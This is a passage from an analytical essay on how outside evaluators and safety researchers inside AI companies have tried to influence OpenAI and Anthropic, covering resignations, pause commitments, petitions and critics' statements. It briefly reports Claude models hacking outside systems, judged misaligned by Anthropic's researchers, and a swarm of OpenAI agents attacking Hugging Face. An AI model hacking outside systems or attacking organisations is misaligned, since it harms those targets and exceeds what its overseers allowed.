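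Evaluators that sell their services have the greatest need to be paid by someone other than the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a large consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Companies could instead contribute to a pool that pays evaluators, as the central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. Governments could also pay, but they may want their own country's companies to win and could be reluctant to fund evaluations that might reflect badly on them.

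A company that chooses its evaluator can shop for a lenient one, even if someone else pays the evaluator. Suppose, using invented figures, that five honest evaluators each independently have a 70% chance of objecting to a model. If a third party assigns one at random, the company has a 30% chance of avoiding an objection. If the company can learn all five evaluators' views before choosing, it needs only one of them to approve. The chance that all five would object is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the company can avoid an objection about 83% of the time even though every evaluator is honest.

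Cotra argues that published evidence would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators, because other scientists could see who had done a poor job. Assigning evaluators to companies would address the problem more directly, but there may be too few qualified evaluators for this to work well. Evaluators also lack settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and the field needs far more concrete evidence before formal audits can be very meaningful.

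Embedded evaluators can help produce that evidence because they can read internal documents, notice which problems worry the staff and ask follow-up questions. But they spend their days with the people whose work they judge, and may come to like them or hope for a job at the company. Confidentiality can also limit the help they get from their own colleagues. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people who can notice if a team is becoming too sympathetic to its hosts. Anthropic has also approached Hugging Face about evaluation. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

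Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their questions. AI companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge still lets them choose which ones.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. A related code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from sending questions to a finished model to examining its weights.

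A legal right to access could have prevented Anthropic from dropping the check on its computing power. But evaluators would still need the expertise to understand what they received, and a regulator can be captured too. Compelling access might also make staff more guarded. METR got some of its information from about fifteen interviews, and employees who expect a regulator to use their answers against the company may bring a lawyer and volunteer nothing.

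## Safety researchers inside AI companies: what they changed and why some left

Many safety researchers took jobs at AI companies because employees can read documents that a company would redact for an outside evaluator, and can argue against a decision before the company makes it. Most of their requests never become public, so the best-documented attempts to change a company are those in which somebody resigned, leaked documents or obtained a promise that outsiders could check.

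### The group that left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These accounts describe a loss of trust more than a particular demand that OpenAI refused, so they don't show what the group could have achieved by staying.

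Some of these researchers had already changed OpenAI's products a great deal. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is trained to behave in ways that the second model rates highly. The researchers wanted AI to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. OpenAI later used this safety technique to train ChatGPT. It made models easier to control and also helped turn them into a hugely successful product. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only a little, partly because companies would soon have found something similar. Like other replaceability arguments, this is hard to check.

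The departures also gave OpenAI a new competitor, Anthropic, which trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it at once. The Atlantic later reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had encouraged OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT out that November. Some early supporters had expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind its rivals. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later said this had been a general approach rather than an explicit commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

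### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's commitment was unusually specific, but smaller than many people assumed. The team was due 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled within a year, that share would fall to less than 7%. The announcement also didn't say how much the team would get in any particular year.

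The team did publish research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI didn't publish figures that would settle the matter, but Leike was in a position to know, and the unnamed sources supported his account.

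The promise was of some use to outsiders because reporters could ask about the 20% figure, whereas a vague commitment to "invest heavily in safety" would have been impossible to break. The promise was less useful to the team, which apparently had no way to make managers hand over the computers.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Within two weeks the company set up a safety committee of board members, including Altman, who left it that September. Leike joined Anthropic.

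Sutskever's seat on the board hadn't given him control either. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Sutskever changed sides and signed it too, and Altman was back within five days. The board hadn't given safety as its reason, so this wasn't a clear test of safety staff's power. It does show how effective a threat to leave can be when nearly everyone joins in. Many of those employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that the crisis had put at risk.

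### Equity and silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its AI approached human ability. OpenAI's exit agreement would have barred him for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. He refused to sign, although he risked losing equity he had already earned. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and by his own estimate made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

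Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause threatening people's equity, and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then published company documents containing such clauses, some of which he had signed, though he may not have read them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't take away vested equity, even from people who had refused to sign, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

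This is one of the clearest successes any critic has had at an AI company, because outsiders know what the company's rule was, what Kokotajlo did and how the rule changed. But his refusal had achieved nothing visible until leaked documents embarrassed OpenAI, so the people who gave them to Vox deserve much of the credit. OpenAI also conceded little. It gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and it didn't have to change how it built or released models.

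The agreements also make the earlier record less reliable. Some former OpenAI employees were keeping quiet before May 2024 to protect their savings, so their silence doesn't show that they had few complaints. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that the company wouldn't enforce them.

That June, Kokotajlo and a dozen other current and former AI company employees called for protecting staff who warn the public about serious risks. California's SB 53 later gave some AI company staff legal protection when they report such risks. Legislators had other reasons to act, but the former employees could at least describe the problem from experience.

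### Anthropic's safety policy and its imitators

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which safety staff had helped to write. The policy set out levels of danger and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready. Staff who thought the company was moving too fast could now point to a written rule instead of relying on persuasion.

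OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have similar policies. If Anthropic's staff caused even part of this, they had more effect on the industry than most outside critics can hope to have.

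Other causes also contributed, and OpenAI and Google might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. METR had prototyped this sort of policy from outside, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Rivals also copied the policy's form more closely than its promise to stop. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

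At Anthropic, the policy did affect a product. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it switched on stricter safeguards. But outsiders know about the decision mainly from Anthropic, and they can't tell whether safety staff had to fight for it. Critics also say Anthropic had been quietly loosening other parts of the policy, including protections against insiders stealing the model.

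The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed. Two of them are that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks, and that it wrote a weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules for models it uses only internally.

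Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Karnofsky's argument that rivals might carry on if Anthropic stopped alone supports him, but that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing would set it back, and Anthropic removed the commitment as that was becoming a real prospect. When the company announced in November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, it no longer had a unilateral commitment to pause.

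In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also listed decisions from the past year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety, including supporting SB 53, adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even where Anthropic had a choice, the list is little evidence of who persuaded the company. Safety staff may have been decisive, or Amodei may have wanted these things all along.

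He conceded other points. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this claim, and its own researchers judged the behaviour misaligned in their alignment assessment. They were more candid than the company had been with Congress, and their view eventually prevailed, though outside criticism may have been decisive.

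The result of Calvin's complaint about lobbying is the easiest to trace. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled this better. In an essay the next month, he wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had also opposed an attempt to block state laws, so Calvin may have pushed him back to an earlier position. Calvin made his criticism from outside the company and got a substantial public answer, and within weeks Amodei had taken a clearer position.

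### A petition from 1,224 employees

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

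An early count, which used LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company, gives an idea of how widespread this support was.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares don't measure how many employees agreed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and may never have asked most of a company's staff. Mowshowitz thought the letter went about as far as it could while still attracting so many important names. The president of MIRI, which wants a halt, complained that the letter still played down the danger and objected to its opening promise of a "dramatically better future".

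It was easy for the companies to endorse the letter because none of its requests were directed at them. This doesn't make their support insincere, since no company can build an international system for slowing AI by itself. But an employee petition stops putting pressure on a chief executive who signs it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was helping to make models more capable rather than researching safety.

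Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, rather than fake. Their researchers understood the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

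He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is a weaker claim than his posts might suggest, because someone who heard only that neither company was "acting responsibly" could easily assume he had witnessed a breach of the rules. His admission also makes him more credible, since a critic who wanted only to damage Anthropic would have little reason to volunteer it.

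Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked shares he already had, Coxon gave up shares he hadn't yet earned. He also still held equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic lost customers or investors. But he accused OpenAI too, and the temporary ban he suggested would have hurt both companies, so his OpenAI shares gave him a reason to say less.

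Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. An interview that The Wall Street Journal published 18 minutes before he posted helped, but paddo thinks the main reason was that people still working at the companies said he was right.

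Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to find one. His percentage is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for measuring this risk. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence because it describes work that he leads.

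Other colleagues backed Coxon. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had responded in agreement, and paddo names two researchers there who called his account "broadly accurate".

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay about slowing AI development. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

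### Does agreement mean influence?

The first argument for influence is that Hubinger could say this publicly. Thomson's colleagues in the Johnson administration voiced their doubts only internally, where their superiors could domesticate them. Hubinger told millions of people that his employer had no adequate plan, two months before the company sold shares to the public. Legislators could quote him, and other employees could see that a senior colleague had spoken up.

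In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). METR's team was soon working inside Anthropic, and its criticism of the company's risk report answers part of paddo's complaint that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

It is much less clear that Coxon caused any of this. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It doesn't give the resignation as a reason. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and a plan that needed arrangements with evaluators was probably under way before 8 September. Coxon may have affected the plan's timing or the attention it received.

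The case for absorption rests on how differently the two men would deal with a danger they both recognised.

| | Employees' letter | Coxon's posts | Amodei's September essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | Prepare the means to slow it later | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models | Slow it down, without halting training |
| Who should decide | Governments, through an international effort | Not a private company alone | Anthropic first, then companies and governments together |
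| What Anthropic must do now | Nothing | Stop racing | Admit outside evaluators |

Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept the strategy that Coxon had resigned over. Agreement like this can weaken criticism, because a chief executive who says he shares his critic's fears avoids an argument about the evidence that he might lose. He can move on to his own solution, and listeners may not notice that it leaves out what the critic asked for.

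Coxon also disputed Amodei's account of his criticism. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), an essay by MIRI's president, describes the CNN interview in which Amodei was asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, which suggests that he and the company agree less than it appears.

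Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. If the leading company sets the pace, it may keep its lead. This objection applies less to the later steps in Amodei's plan, which would need governments, but the first step was the only one in Anthropic's power and the only one that came with a commitment.

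Neither Coxon nor Hubinger looks co-opted, judging by whether the critic changed position and whether the institution changed its conduct. Coxon kept his position, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. Hubinger stayed, but he stated his fears in terms that no company would choose for its publicity. Anthropic's response is harder to judge. Critics inside and outside the company won more scrutiny of the race, and Anthropic made a real change by giving evaluators access. But the race went on, and METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives no sign that the company had slowed down.

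An actual slowdown would be better evidence of influence than sympathetic replies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model because of such a limit while rivals carry on, it will be much harder to argue that the company has simply absorbed its critics.

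The employees' request to the government had mixed results. Grech reports that two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The White House accord on outside evaluators came later, and the administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure gives anyone the means to slow development.

### "Not a safe AI company"

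On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

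The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the physicist Max Tegmark. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed, as did Peter Railton, the philosopher who had replied to Williams about George the chemist. So did the heads of MIRI, of several groups that want to pause AI, and of the Midas Project, another of the critics OpenAI had subpoenaed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Coxon was not on the list that day, and nobody on it named a frontier AI company as their current employer.

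Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the center "joined" the coalition, although the contact addresses on the statement's website are the center's. The signatories included Hendrycks, the center's director, who has advised xAI, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company. These connections are relevant, but they can't explain why so many people with no stake in a rival also signed.

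Some of the charges are easier to check than others. Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause, and it does warn about self-improving AI while using AI to speed up its research. The charge that its lobbying was self-serving is more disputable, since the company supported SB 53 and, by Amodei's account, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A reader could also accept that no company building superintelligence is safe and still think Anthropic is safer than the others. The statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing as well, and singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company.

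This is awkward for safety researchers who work there. Whatever they achieve in private, their presence helps Anthropic attract investors and staff who might otherwise have stayed away. Carlsmith had worried that his job would suggest more approval than he felt, and the coalition's complaint in effect extended that worry to hundreds of such jobs. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

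The coalition had little chance of agreeing on what Anthropic should do instead, because Verdon wants faster progress and MIRI wants a halt. In its statement, the coalition asks readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". This gives the public a reason to distrust Anthropic but, unlike Calvin's complaint about state law, doesn't give managers a demand they could meet.

### The "race to the top"

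An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. In his November essay, Amodei explains, much as Karnofsky does, why rivals copy Anthropic, but he says more about recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

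This gives safety researchers a kind of influence they wouldn't have as outsiders, because they can affect a company by declining to work for it. It also fits Hirschman's view that managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. The evidence is thin, though, because Amodei hasn't published a list of the practices that spread this way and only hears about the conversations second-hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Rivals would then get a false impression of how much the practice mattered.

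Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators is a better-documented example, because he made it publicly within hours and said whose idea he was copying. However, a promise is easier to copy than an arrangement that lets evaluators publish unwelcome findings. Rivals also copied Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic later removed the part that would have been most burdensome.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to get others to improve their safety practices, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best practices anyone has are still inadequate, winning the first race doesn't make up for speeding up the second. Amodei says the strategy also works to some extent for a company that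 isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

The value of this bargain depends on whether careful work can make superintelligence safe enough in the time available. Amodei believes it can, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hubinger, who leads the research that would have to succeed, says there is no plan yet. An employee who thinks the safeguards aren't ready now has to persuade the company's leaders to pause. Until February 2026, the employee could hold the company to a written promise to do so.
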